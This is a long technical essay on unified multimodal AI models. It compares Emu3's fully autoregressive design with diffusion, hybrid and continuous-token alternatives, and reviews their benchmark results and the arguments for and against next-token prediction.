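Because UniAR's image tokens are discrete, its developers could use several techniques from language modelling. They converted the training images to tokens in advance, which cut the time per training step from 35.4 seconds with continuous tokens to 24.5. In all autoregressive generation, a badly chosen token becomes part of the context for every later one. To counter this, the developers randomly flipped some of the input bits during training but kept the correct bits as the target, so the model learned to continue sensibly after an error. This made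 it stable enough for reinforcement learning, in which it generated varied images and received rewards for good ones.

On OneIG-EN, a test of English text in generated images, UniAR scored 0.873, while BAGEL, which does not round its images, scored 0.244. This is surprising because small letters are among the first things that rounding should make illegible. Part of UniAR's score comes from reinforcement learning that rewarded legible text, as measured by a text-recognition program, but it had already reached 0.711 before that training. At this level of quality, training data and the choice of tokenizer evidently matter more than whether the tokens are continuous.

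UniAR keeps more of Emu3's design than BAGEL does. It uses a cross-entropy loss for both text and images. It also uses a single tokenizer for both understanding and generation, so it can answer questions about a picture it has just made without encoding it again. Peng and colleagues still gave image generation four transformer layers of its own to reduce competition between the tasks, which suggests that the competition Deng and colleagues found in BAGEL probably has causes beyond its mix of two losses. UniAR also scores lower than BAGEL on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images (44.3 against 55.3). Its developers attribute this partly to the lack of text-only data in pre-training.

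Hybrid models use diffusion, which is hard to reconcile with Wang's statement that next-token prediction removes the need for it, and BAAI's own Emu3.5 also has diffusion parts.

### Autoregression without a codebook

*Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* (Li, Tian et al., 2024) argued that autoregression doesn't need discrete tokens. At each position, it needs a loss that compares the model's predicted distribution with the real token, and a way to sample from that distribution. A codebook makes both easy because the model can give every entry a probability, which it can't do for vectors of real numbers, since they have infinitely many possible values. The model also can't just output its best guess, because the best guess under a squared error is the average of all plausible patches, which is blurry.

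Their solution, MAR, uses a very small diffusion model for each token. The transformer reads the earlier tokens and outputs a vector z. A small network, the diffusion head, then starts from noise and removes it step by step, with z as its guide, until it arrives at a value for the next token x. The loss is

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, z)‖²

This is the diffusion loss of Ho and colleagues, applied to one token instead of a whole image. The error also passes back through z, so it trains the transformer along with the head. In the standard version, the head has 21 million parameters, about 5% of the total, and takes 100 steps per token. Li and colleagues found that these steps account for about 10% of the generation time. *Fast Autoregressive Models for Continuous Latent Generation* (2025) nevertheless treats the repeated runs of the head as the design's main inefficiency.

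The team compared continuous and discrete tokens in models of about 400 million parameters, trained for equally long on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They also varied the order in which the model generated tokens and whether attention ran only backwards or in both directions. The table gives FID scores without guidance; lower scores are better.

| Order and attention | Discrete tokens | Continuous tokens |
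|---|---|---|
| Row by row, backwards only | 19.58 | 19.23 |
| Random order, backwards only | 16.22 | 13.07 |
| Random order, both directions | 8.75 | 3.43 |
| Random order, both directions, several tokens per step | 8.79 | 3.50 |

Emu3 generates images as described in the first row, where switching to continuous tokens made almost no difference. Changing the order and the attention improved the discrete model by about 11 points. If the result carries over to Emu3, its reading order does more harm than its rounding. But it may well not carry over, because these models generated small pictures from a class label, and Emu3 has about 20 times as many parameters to learn which patches are neighbours. The gaps also shrink with guidance, where the same change in order and attention improves the discrete model only from 4.92 to 3.50.

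Li and colleagues also separated the effect of the loss from that of the tokenizer. They trained the diffusion head on the discrete tokenizer's vectors, taken just before rounding, and the FID fell from 8.79 to 7.82. With a tokenizer designed for continuous output, it fell to 3.50. Most of the gain in this setting therefore came from a tokenizer that preserves more of the picture.

Whether the best versions of MAR are still autoregressive depends on the definition. They fill in sets of tokens in random order, which Li and colleagues call "next set-of-tokens prediction" because each set depends on the ones before it. By that standard, masked discrete diffusion is autoregressive too. BAAI could therefore count MAR as a success for autoregression only under a definition that also covers Emu3's main rivals. Because these versions of MAR use attention in both directions, they can't reuse stored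 keys and values, but generating several tokens per step makes up for this. MAR generates 256 tokens in 64 steps and, in large batches, takes less than 0.3 seconds per image.

When it generates strictly one token at a time, the design keeps Emu3's sequence but drops the codebook. Text and images no longer share a loss, because text still needs cross-entropy, and the model can no longer compute the exact probability of an image. MAR itself doesn't handle text. *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (2026) lists UniFluid and OmniGen-AR among the unified models that use continuous tokens. NextStep-1 and LatentLM take the same approach.

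### Masked diffusion for text and images together

Diffusion can take over the text as well. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MMaDA*, started from LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model that writes by filling in masked tokens, and added image tokens. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on the hidden tokens, with one extra factor:

L = −E [ (1/t) · ∑ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens) ]

Here t is the probability of hiding each token, and the program picks t at random for every sequence. The factor 1/t compensates for having fewer hidden tokens when t is small. Text and images share this loss, so MMaDA is as simple as Emu3, with one network, one kind of token and one objective.

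MMaDA generates a 512 by 512 image of 1,024 tokens in 50 rounds. On the usual cosine schedule, the number of tokens still hidden after round r is

1,024 × cos(πr / 100)

The model settles one token in the first round and a total of about 300 by the end of round 25. In the last round it fills in 32 at once, when the rest of the picture already narrows down what they can be.

Xin, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lumina-DiMOO*, built a stronger model on the same principle, also starting from LLaDA. They report that it generates images 32 times as fast as Lumina-mGPT 2.0, an autoregressive model. Part of that speedup comes from the tokenizer rather than from parallel generation. Lumina-mGPT 2.0 uses SBER-MoVQGAN, the tokenizer from which BAAI built Emu3's. The Lumina-DiMOO team rated it the best open tokenizer, but it shrinks images only eightfold in each direction, and they wanted shorter sequences.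 They chose a tokenizer that shrinks images sixteenfold in each direction and so produces a quarter as many tokens. An autoregressive model using it would also need only a quarter as many passes.

Each round also takes more computation than an autoregressive step. Every token can attend to every other, so changing one token alters the stored keys and values for all of them, and the model cannot reuse them exactly. Lumina-DiMOO still reuses them for tokens it already predicts confidently, since these tokens hardly change between rounds, and recomputes all keys and values at intervals. This approximation doubles the speed again.

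Masked diffusion removes the fixed reading order, which helps most with editing. To replace an object in the middle of a picture, the program hides the tokens there and the model fills them in from the surroundings on all sides. Lumina-DiMOO can do this without special training. A model that works row by row reaches the gap before it has generated the lower part of the picture, and *Efficient Reinforcement* describes the usual workarounds as incomplete. However, rounding to a codebook still discards fine detail, and Xin and colleagues found that their model does poorly at tasks that depend on it, such as removing haze or noise from a photograph.

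On GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the objects, numbers, colours and positions in the prompt, Lumina-DiMOO scored 0.88 and MMaDA 0.63. The two models have the same number of parameters and nearly the same architecture, so the gap mostly reflects differences in data and training, though Xin and colleagues took the result as a sign of the architecture's potential. The gap is larger than many between models of different designs, so comparing scores in this way is a poor way to judge the designs.

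Masked diffusion works less well for text. When Yang and colleagues let MMaDA fill in a whole answer in any order, it described a painting in one short sentence. It wrote a full paragraph when they split the answer into blocks of 64 tokens and had it complete the blocks from left to right, two tokens per round. Xin and colleagues remark that, at two tokens per round, the method is practically next-token prediction again.

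MMaDA scored below Qwen2-7B, an autoregressive language model, on all six text benchmarks that Yang and colleagues report, although they state in their summary that it surpasses Qwen2-7B in textual reasoning. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, for example, MMaDA scored 73.4 and Qwen2-7B scored 80.2. MMaDA did beat LLaDA on five of the six benchmarks, so adding images had not ruined its language ability.

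Reinforcement learning is also harder because, without the chain rule, the model cannot compute the exact probability of an answer from those of its tokens. LLaDA's developers estimated it by averaging over as many as 128 random maskings. Yang and colleagues found that this took too much computation to repeat throughout training, so they used a rougher estimate, masking a different share of the answer at each update.

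*NExT-OMNI* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extends this family to video and audio. Its model uses discrete flow matching, a relative of masked diffusion that starts from random tokens instead of hidden ones and corrects them over several rounds. Its coverage of audio matters for BAAI's claim to universality, because the Emu3 preprint does not cover audio. Yet the model owes a good deal to autoregression. Luo and colleagues started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary autoregressive language model, and arranged the outputs so that the new model could retain its ability to predict the next token. They also added losses for reconstructing images and sound, because the main loss alone favoured general meaning over detail.

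NExT-OMNI responds only 1.2 times as fast as an autoregressive model, even though it reuses earlier computations. The large speedups in this family come from images. That may be why *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) lists slow inference and weaker sequential reasoning as drawbacks of diffusion-based unified models, while the developers of such models advertise their speed.

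Some developers have already stopped using a single kind of token for every modality. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes newer unified models from the LLaDA family that still generate text by filling in masked tokens but produce images with a continuous decoder. These models avoid the codebook but again need two kinds of generation.

### The "third way" of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced) published *不做Token化，也不搞双系统！多模态模型有了第三条路*. The article presents a model with neither tokenization nor a dual system as a third way for multimodal models, and contrasts it with Emu3's fully discrete approach and Transfusion's hybrid one.

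The work behind the article is a paper from September 2026 by a team from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, the company Horizon Robotics and Beijing Jiaotong University. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Flow*, turn both text and images into continuous vectors and train one transformer on both with flow matching. The text encoder takes eight tokens at a time and converts them into a chunk of vectors. SigLIP 2 converts a whole image into another chunk. The model then generates the chunks in order:

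p(c₁, …, c_K) = ∏ₖ p(cₖ | c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

The model uses the same chain rule as Emu3, but with chunks in place of tokens. It generates each chunk by starting from noise and removing it from the whole chunk at once, using all the finished chunks before it. It can store those chunks' keys and values, as a language model does. Separate decoders then turn the vectors back into words or pixels.

The article's title is therefore an overstatement. Text still begins and ends as tokens, and a separately trained decoder has to recover them from the vectors. Text and images have separate encoders, decoders and feed-forward layers. When Tao and colleagues made text and images share the feed-forward layers, the model's image captions got worse. Text and images share the loss, the method of generation and the attention operation, which is more than they share in BAGEL. *Argus-Unified* had attributed the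 weak results of earlier all-diffusion models partly to the difficulty of mapping text into a continuous space, and this model uses a ready-made text encoder for that step.

The team's main model, MF-1, has a 1.6-billion-parameter transformer and scored 0.82 on GenEval, the same as BAGEL. Tao and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch on 150 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards. That figure excludes the data other teams had already used to train the encoders.

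Tao and colleagues also trained three designs with the same data, schedule and number of trainable parameters. On GenEval, their own design scored 0.71, a hybrid modelled on Transfusion 0.67 and a fully discrete model in the style of Chameleon 0.37. On MMBench, which tests image understanding, they scored 46.7, 33.7 and 38.4 respectively. The hybrid used the same image encoder as their design and a similar transformer, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of generating text by flow matching. The discrete model also represents images differently, so its low GenEval score may reflect a weak tokenizer as much as autoregression.

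BAAI trained Emu3's tokenizer to reproduce pixels. Tao and colleagues compared several kinds of image vectors and found that encoders trained to recognise what a picture shows gave better images and captions than compressors trained, like Emu3's tokenizer, for reconstruction. UniAR's developers also chose a recognition-trained encoder and kept their tokens discrete, so an autoregressive model could adopt this improvement without any diffusion in its transformer.

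Tao and colleagues have not yet shown that MF-1 can replace a language model. For text alone, they mainly report perplexity, which measures how predictable the output is to another language model but is a weak measure of knowledge or reasoning. They leave video and long sequences of mixed text and images to future work. Emu3 already generates video, so MF-1 still covers a narrower range of media.

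### The designs side by side

| Design | Examples | Keeps from autoregression | Gives up | Problem of Emu3 it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two losses in one transformer | BAGEL, Show-o2 | Next-token prediction for text; order between text and images | Single loss; exact image probability | Rounding, reading order and number of passes |
| Diffusion decoder | UniAR | Next-token prediction for text and image content; discrete tokens | Diffusion-free rendering; one code at a time | Number of passes; detail lost by the tokenizer |
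| Continuous tokens with a diffusion head | MAR | Prediction from earlier tokens | Codebook; exact image probability | Rounding; also reading order in the random-order versions |
| Masked or discrete-flow diffusion | MMaDA, Lumina-DiMOO, NExT-OMNI | Discrete tokens; cross-entropy; often left-to-right blocks for text | Chain rule over tokens; exact reuse of keys and values | Reading order; number of passes for images |
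| Flow matching on continuous chunks | MF-1 | Chain rule over chunks; stored keys and values | Token-by-token text; cross-entropy in the main model | Rounding, reading order and number of passes |

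## Arguments for and against one method for all data

Some arguments about autoregression do not depend on any benchmark. Mathematics settles a few, others depend on how well real networks learn, and Huang's view of intelligence is closer to a preference.

### Any data can become tokens

Huang chose autoregression mainly because it suits every kind of data. In the Geopolitechs interview, he says that a system with a separate architecture for each modality cannot be called general. He also wants to train models on data from scientific experiments and molecular measurements.

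The chain rule of probability supports using autoregression for all data, since it is exact for any sequence of tokens. But it does not determine how much data or computation a network needs to learn the probabilities. If a program rearranged the letters of every book by one fixed rule, the chain rule would still be exact, but the text would be much harder for a language model to learn.

The argument also doesn't single out autoregression, because a masked diffusion model can use the same tokens. *Mind-Omni* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with brain signals, which Huang expects autoregression to cover. Lu and colleagues trained a tokenizer to turn fMRI scans, which record brain activity, into codebook entries, and added these to a masked diffusion model for text and images. The model can predict a brain response from a picture, reconstruct the picture from the response, or answer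 questions based on a scan. Seven such tasks share one loss and differ only in which tokens are given and which are hidden. Lu and colleagues chose diffusion to avoid imposing a generation order on signals that occur together.

### How much the tokens can hold

Turning an image into tokens discards detail. For a 512 by 512 picture, Emu3's tokens can carry 61,440 bits, about 1% of the 6.3 million bits in the raw pixels. If two pictures produce the same tokens, the transformer can't tell them apart, however much it is trained.

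Raw bits overstate the loss, though, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The autoregressive transformer that Ho and colleagues used for comparison needed 2.80 bits per colour value, instead of 8, to encode tiny photographs exactly. At that rate, a 512 by 512 picture would take 2.2 million bits, many of them describing detail too fine to see. The actual number is probably lower, since large photographs change less from pixel to pixel.

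Diffusion models usually compress their images too, but they can keep more information than Emu3 does. BAGEL's compressor keeps 65,536 numbers for a picture of this size, or about a million bits if each number takes 16 bits, although not all of that precision is useful. Emu3 would need about 70,000 tokens to hold as many bits. But autoregressive models can also keep more than Emu3 does. UniAR stores up to 262,144 bits per picture in discrete tokens, and MAR works without a codebook. The loss of information is therefore a sound objection to Emu3's tokenizer but a weak one to autoregression in general.

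### Masked diffusion is autoregression in every order

Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved that the loss used to train masked diffusion models equals the loss of an any-order autoregressive model. Such a model learns to predict a sequence in every possible order, instead of only from left to right:

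L = −E ∑ₖ log p(x_π(k) | x_π(1), …, x_π(k−1))

Here π is a random order of the positions, and E is the average over all orders. The sentence "the cat sat" has six possible orders. In one of them, the model predicts "cat" first, then "sat" from "cat", then "the" from both. A masked diffusion model learns the same predictions by filling in hidden words. When "the" and "sat" are hidden, for example, the model has to predict each of them from "cat".

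The two losses are equal because every such prediction carries the same weight in both. Take a sequence of n tokens, and consider the task of predicting one particular token from k particular others. In any-order training, this task comes up when the random order begins with those k tokens and continues with the target. The probability of that is

k! (n − k − 1)! / n!

In masked diffusion, the program hides each token with probability t, so exactly those k tokens stay visible with probability tⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − t)ᵏ. The loss includes a factor of 1/t, and averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives

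∫ tⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − t)ᵏ dt = k! (n − k − 1)! / n!

For predicting "sat" from "cat" alone, both formulas give 1/6.

Ou and colleagues credit Hoogeboom and colleagues with an earlier version of the result. Conversely, *Scale-Wise VAR is Secretly Discrete Diffusion* (2025) follows Austin and colleagues in describing ordinary autoregression as a special case of discrete diffusion that hides tokens one at a time, starting from the end. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) uses the two names interchangeably. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) applies the result beyond text, to MaskGIT, an image generator that fills in masked tokens.

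This complicates Huang's position that autoregression can model any data and that diffusion cannot model language. Both claims can be true for masked diffusion only if something about the left-to-right order is essential.

The theorem covers only training. *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025) points out that many programs depart from it when they generate, because they reveal several tokens at once and treat them as independent. If a sentence could end equally well with "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that chooses the two words independently will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. The theorem also doesn't cover diffusion on continuous values, which Stable Diffusion and most hybrids use.

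Learning every order is also a bigger task than learning one, since even ten tokens have about 3.6 million possible orders. Ou and colleagues note that a trained model will generally give the same sentence different probabilities depending on the order in which it predicts the tokens, but suggest that this mixture of orders may make the model more robust. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) shows that a model can learn which orders to favour if each position has its own masking schedule.

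Block diffusion makes the choice between autoregression and diffusion a matter of degree, at least for discrete tokens. It generates blocks of tokens from left to right and uses masked diffusion within each block. With one token per block it is autoregression, and with a single block for the whole sequence it is ordinary masked diffusion. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all large diffusion language models now work in blocks, mostly of 4 to 32 tokens. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, finds that many of the most effective recent systems are hybrids.

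### Can diffusion model language?

Huang compares diffusion to ink dispersing in water. He says it produces realistic pictures but captures little of the relationships between the objects in them. The words, characters and events of a novel form a far more complex network, and he says diffusion methods "cannot effectively model such relationships" or infer what will happen next.

His own account of language models weakens this argument. He credits the transformer with finding connections between any two characters in *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a long Chinese novel. Diffusion language models such as LLaDA are transformers too, and their attention runs in both directions.

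Huang's criticism better fits some early text diffusion models, which added noise to the vectors that represent words, much as image models add noise to pixels. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that real words occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible vectors, so denoising often led to vectors that matched no word. Rounding to the nearest word then produced incoherent text. Discrete diffusion avoids this problem because every intermediate state consists of tokens.

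Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a successor to its Gemini Diffusion of 2025, starts with random tokens instead of masked ones and refines 256 of them at a time. The company made it by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma can still generate text autoregressively, so researchers can compare both methods with the same weights. The table also includes Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception whose size is not public.

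| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 54.3 | 63.3 | 73.8 | – |
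| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

A model that solves 69% of hard competition problems is evidently capturing logical connections, so Huang's claim that diffusion cannot do this is wrong. But DiffusionGemma loses up to 15 points of accuracy on these tests when it generates by diffusion. Google DeepMind attributes the gap between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 partly to the short retraining and to a final training stage that put speed ahead of quality. DiffusionGemma's answers are also shorter, averaging about 4,000 tokens compared with Gemma 4's 7,200, which leaves less room for reasoning. The comparison probably favours autoregression, because DiffusionGemma's weights came from an autoregressive model.

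Other diffusion models now score about as well as autoregressive models of modest strength. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the LLaDA family to 100 billion parameters. Its successor, *LLaDA2.1* (2026), averages 73.5 over a range of benchmarks, compared with 73.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 71.5 for Ling-flash-2.0, both autoregressive. The Qwen model has less than a third as many parameters, so LLaDA2.1 matches its score but not its efficiency. LLaDA2.1's average falls to 72.3 in its faster mode, which generates about six tokens per pass instead of under four.

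Mercury 3, which Inception released in October 2026, is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while generating 1,068 tokens per second. In one customer's test of 50 live web-navigation tasks, it completed half, more than OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol did. Hiner's *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (2026) places it level with the low- and mid-tier models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Diffusion models can therefore compete for much commercial language work, but they haven't matched the strongest autoregressive models.

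The computation needed for training may be part of the reason. A widely cited 2025 estimate by Nie and colleagues was that a masked diffusion model needs 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive one to predict text equally well. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check this and got a similar figure, 17.8, with the older scoring method. But that method averages over random orders of revealing tokens, which the models don't use when they generate text. When they instead revealed one token at a time, always the one the model was most confident about, they could use the chain rule to calculate the exact probability of the text, and the figure fell to 12.8. Block diffusion, combined with an architecture that processes finished and noisy tokens separately, lowered it to 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 with blocks of four.

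The penalty shrinks as the model comes closer to autoregression, which suggests that the left-to-right order suits language. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from a much smaller experiment. Its diffusion model learned more slowly than its autoregressive one with the same data and number of training steps, despite having 32% more parameters.

Diffusion may work better than autoregression when text is scarce. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) cites experiments in which diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones after repeated training on a limited collection of text. This is probably because each repetition hides different words, which gives the model new tasks. Huang believes that AI developers are reaching the limits of language data and proposes training on other kinds of data, but diffusion may also get more out of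 existing text.

### Reading order and accumulating errors

Since the chain rule is exact in any order, a perfect model would generate equally good pictures from top to bottom or from the centre outwards. Real models are imperfect, and some orders make the predictions harder. A model that works row by row has to draw a lake's far shore before the reflection in the water. The prompt helps by specifying from the start what the picture should contain, but rarely where every edge goes. Li and colleagues' experiments with MAR suggest that the effect of order can be large, at least for small models.

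Text has a natural order, but following it can be a disadvantage when the answer has to come before the reasoning. Google DeepMind asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer first. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but it changed the answer at the start to −25 while filling in the reasoning. This is a single example with both models' thinking modes turned off, and an autoregressive model that can reason first doesn't need to guess the answer.

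The related objection is that errors accumulate. In its simplest form, it assumes that each token has the same small chance of ruining everything after it. If that chance is one in a thousand, a 4,096-token picture survives with probability

0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 1.7%

The assumption that any wrong token ruins the output is too pessimistic. If it were true, even a one in ten thousand chance of error per token would leave only about one in 200,000 of Emu3's five-second clips usable, yet the model does generate usable clips of that length. Most errors must be harmless or recoverable. For example, a slightly wrong patch of grass can still look like grass, and the model can generate the next patch to match it.

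A subtler version of this argument is that the model sees the correct earlier tokens during training but sees its own when it generates. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describe path-finding experiments by Bachmann and Nagarajan in which models reached 100% accuracy in training and then failed completely when tested. A model that is shown the correct start of a path can learn to continue it without learning how to choose the first turn. This is a weakness of the standard training method, but it can be reduced, and UniAR's developers did so by flipping some of the input bits.

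Wyatt and colleagues also cite evidence that language models look further ahead than their training task requires. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, researchers could predict the next two or three tokens from activity in its middle layers.

Early mistakes can also affect later output in diffusion models. In standard masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in, so an early mistake affects later rounds. *LLaDA2.1* addresses this by letting the model edit tokens it has already written. DiffusionGemma can change any token in the current block but not in finished ones, so errors can still carry over from block to block. Whether autoregression or diffusion is more prone to this problem depends on the task and on how many tokens the diffusion model finalizes at once.

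### Reusing the tools of language modelling

BAAI's practical argument for autoregression is that developers can reuse what they have built for language models, as BAAI did with the design of Llama 2 and with DPO. Diffusion models can reuse much of this too. DiffusionGemma started from Gemma 4's finished weights, and the conversion took less than 10% as many training tokens as Gemma 4. Google DeepMind calls this common practice for text diffusion, because training such a model from scratch costs so much. Autoregression thus remains the cheaper way to train language skills initially, but developers can then carry those skills over to a diffusion model.

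The hardware argument depends on how many people use a model at the same time. An H100, a widely used AI processor, can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. An autoregressive model serving a single user has to read its weights again for every token, so the processor spends most of its time waiting. A diffusion model works on a whole block of tokens each time it reads its weights, which is how DiffusionGemma reaches nearly five times Gemma 4's speed. A company with many users can process their requests together, and from about 32 simultaneous requests, the autoregressive model delivers more tokens per second in total.

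### Is intelligence prediction from the past?

Huang's most basic reason for preferring autoregression is his view that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future. Animals use experience to decide whether to flee, and people study old data to forecast the economy. He sees next-token training as a form of evolution, in which each prediction is an attempt and the data reinforce the connections that worked.

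The analogy works best where the order of the tokens follows time. The rows of a still picture have no order in time. Even in video, most of Emu3's steps move across space. A five-second clip takes 122,880 vision-token predictions, and only 29 of them move on to a new group of frames.

Diffusion models can also predict the future from the past. A diffusion model that receives the opening seconds of a video and generates the rest does what Huang describes, but it predicts many tokens or pixels at once. His principle explains why prediction is a good training task but gives little reason to predict one token at a time.

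No experiment in this debate tests whether prediction is the essence of intelligence. Huang does not think engineers should wait for a theory, and he points out that the Wright brothers flew before anyone fully understood aerodynamics. He says that whether a technology works "has to be demonstrated through real results".

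## What Emu3's benchmark scores show

BAAI's modest claim is that autoregression alone can compete with specialised models, and the main evidence is the benchmark scores in its September 2024 preprint, *Emu3*. BAAI compared the model mainly with SDXL (a diffusion image generator from the Stable Diffusion family), LLaVA-1.6 (a compositional vision-language model) and Open-Sora 1.2 (an open diffusion model for video). It calls SDXL a flagship model, although SDXL was more than a year old by then. The generation and understanding scores come from separately tuned versions of Emu3.

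### Images from short and long prompts

On GenEval, which uses short prompts and checks each picture with an object-detection program, Emu3 scored 0.66, compared with 0.55 for SDXL, 0.63 for Transfusion and 0.74 for Stable Diffusion 3. Emu3's score is for prompts that GPT-4V had expanded into longer descriptions. With the original prompts, Emu3 scored 0.54, which BAAI reports only in the appendix. SDXL's score is also for the original prompts, so the two models are effectively tied, because chance alone can produce a difference of 0.01 on a test of 553 prompts with four images each.

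The overall score is the average of six categories. Rewriting raised Emu3's score for placing objects correctly from 0.17 to 0.49, and its score for giving each object the right colour from 0.21 to 0.45. These two categories account for three quarters of the overall gain, so part of it probably came from GPT-4V spelling out the scene. BAAI rewrote the prompts because Emu3 is weak with short ones. That is a fair reason if the competing model also gets rewritten prompts, as DALL·E 3 did when it scored 0.67, about the same as Emu3.

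Results were similar on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether colours, shapes and textures end up on the right objects. With the original prompts, Emu3 was behind SDXL on colour (0.61 against 0.64) and shape (0.47 against 0.54) but ahead on texture (0.62 against 0.56). With rewritten prompts, it was ahead of SDXL on all three.

Emu3 has a clearer lead over SDXL on DPG-Bench, where the prompts are already long and a vision-language model answers questions about each image. Emu3 scored 80.6 before DPO and 81.6 after it, compared with 74.7 for SDXL. DALL·E 3 (83.5) and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (84.1) scored somewhat higher.

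On MS-COCO, a collection of ordinary captioned photographs, Emu3 did worse than several diffusion and hybrid models. Its FID over 30,000 prompts was 12.8, compared with 6.78 for Transfusion and 9.93 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (lower is better). BAAI gives no FID for SDXL. It bases its claim that Emu3 beats SDXL on CLIP similarity scores, which are nearly equal. For how well the images match their captions, Emu3 scored 0.313 and SDXL scored 0.310.

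After DPO, Emu3's FID worsened to 19.3, but people preferred the resulting images. FID measures how closely generated images resemble a reference collection of photographs, while BAAI had trained Emu3 on pictures chosen for being attractive. The poor FID is therefore only weak evidence that Emu3's images look bad.

BAAI's human evaluation is a more direct test of how the images look. For each of the 100 prompts BAAI collected, three people rated the images on visual quality and on how well they followed the prompt. On a weighted combination of the two ratings, Emu3 scored higher than SDXL and level with DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 5.2. However, 100 prompts is a small sample. If raters chose between two equally good models on each prompt, luck could move a model's share of wins by about ten percentage points either way. BAAI also ran the comparison itself, and did not report in the preprint how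 it weighted the two ratings or whether the raters knew which model had made each image.

### Video

VBench rates generated videos on 16 qualities, such as smooth motion and whether the requested objects appear. Emu3's total score of 80.96 put it fifth of the 14 models in BAAI's comparison, and the other 13 all use diffusion. It scored higher than Open-Sora 1.2 (79.76) but lower than the open model CogVideoX-5B (81.61) and two commercial systems, the July 2024 version of Kling (81.85) and Runway's Gen-3 (82.32). One press report wrongly placed Emu3 ahead of both commercial systems.

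Emu3's clips contained the most movement, scoring 79.3 compared with 71.0 for the next model. But Emu3 was the worst at showing the human action that the prompt asked for, scoring 77.7 when every other model scored at least 86. The total score hides much of this weakness because visual quality counts four times as much as the match to the prompt. *PixelUMM* (Wei, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists partial scores for newer models that show this weighting.

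Part of the total score is also due to the two extra networks that stabilized and enlarged Emu3's clips before scoring. Even so, the video result is some of BAAI's best evidence, because a model that uses no diffusion came within 1.4 points of the best system in the table.

### Questions about images

BAAI summarises Emu3's image understanding as an average over twelve benchmarks. The scores in its table average 62.1 for Emu3 and 61.7 for LLaVA-1.6. But LLaVA-1.6 scored higher on eight of the twelve, and Emu3's higher average comes mainly from two tests. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, Emu3 scored 687 out of 1,000 and LLaVA-1.6 scored 532. On ChartQA, which tests understanding of charts, Emu3 scored 68.6 and LLaVA-1.6 scored 54.8. Emu3 scored lower on MMMU's college-level questions (31.6 against 35.1) and on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of a broad range of visual skills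 (58.5 against 67.4).

This pattern fits how BAAI built Emu3. The text-rich images in its training data should help it with reading. MMMU also requires background knowledge. LLaVA-1.6 started from Vicuna, an already trained language model, while Emu3 learned language from scratch alongside images and video.

Emu3 looks stronger against other models without a pretrained image encoder. It beat EVE-7B, which unlike Emu3 starts from Vicuna, by 58.5 to 52.3 on MMBench and by 68.2 to 56.8 on SEED-Bench, another multiple-choice test. EVE-7B scored higher on two older question sets, VQAv2 and GQA.

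None of these tests checks whether a unified model can give the same answer in text and in an image. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested this for Emu3 and six other unified models in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026). They asked 2,164 questions from existing text benchmarks twice, once for a text answer and once for an image with the answer written in it. As a control, they supplied the correct answer and asked for an image of that text. A large vision-language model graded the results.

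The models' scores below measure correctness on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen-Image, a diffusion-based image generator, has scores only for the two image tests.

| Model | Answer in text | Answer in an image | Copying a given answer into an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 46.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| BAGEL | 77.0 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 56.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-Image | – | 6.5 | 48.4 |

Emu3 failed at answering in pictures, and BAGEL, which generates images by flow matching, did no better. The mismatch between text and picture answers is less surprising in Emu3, because BAAI tuned separate copies of the model for understanding and generation. But a shared set of tokens is evidently not enough to make knowledge available in both forms.

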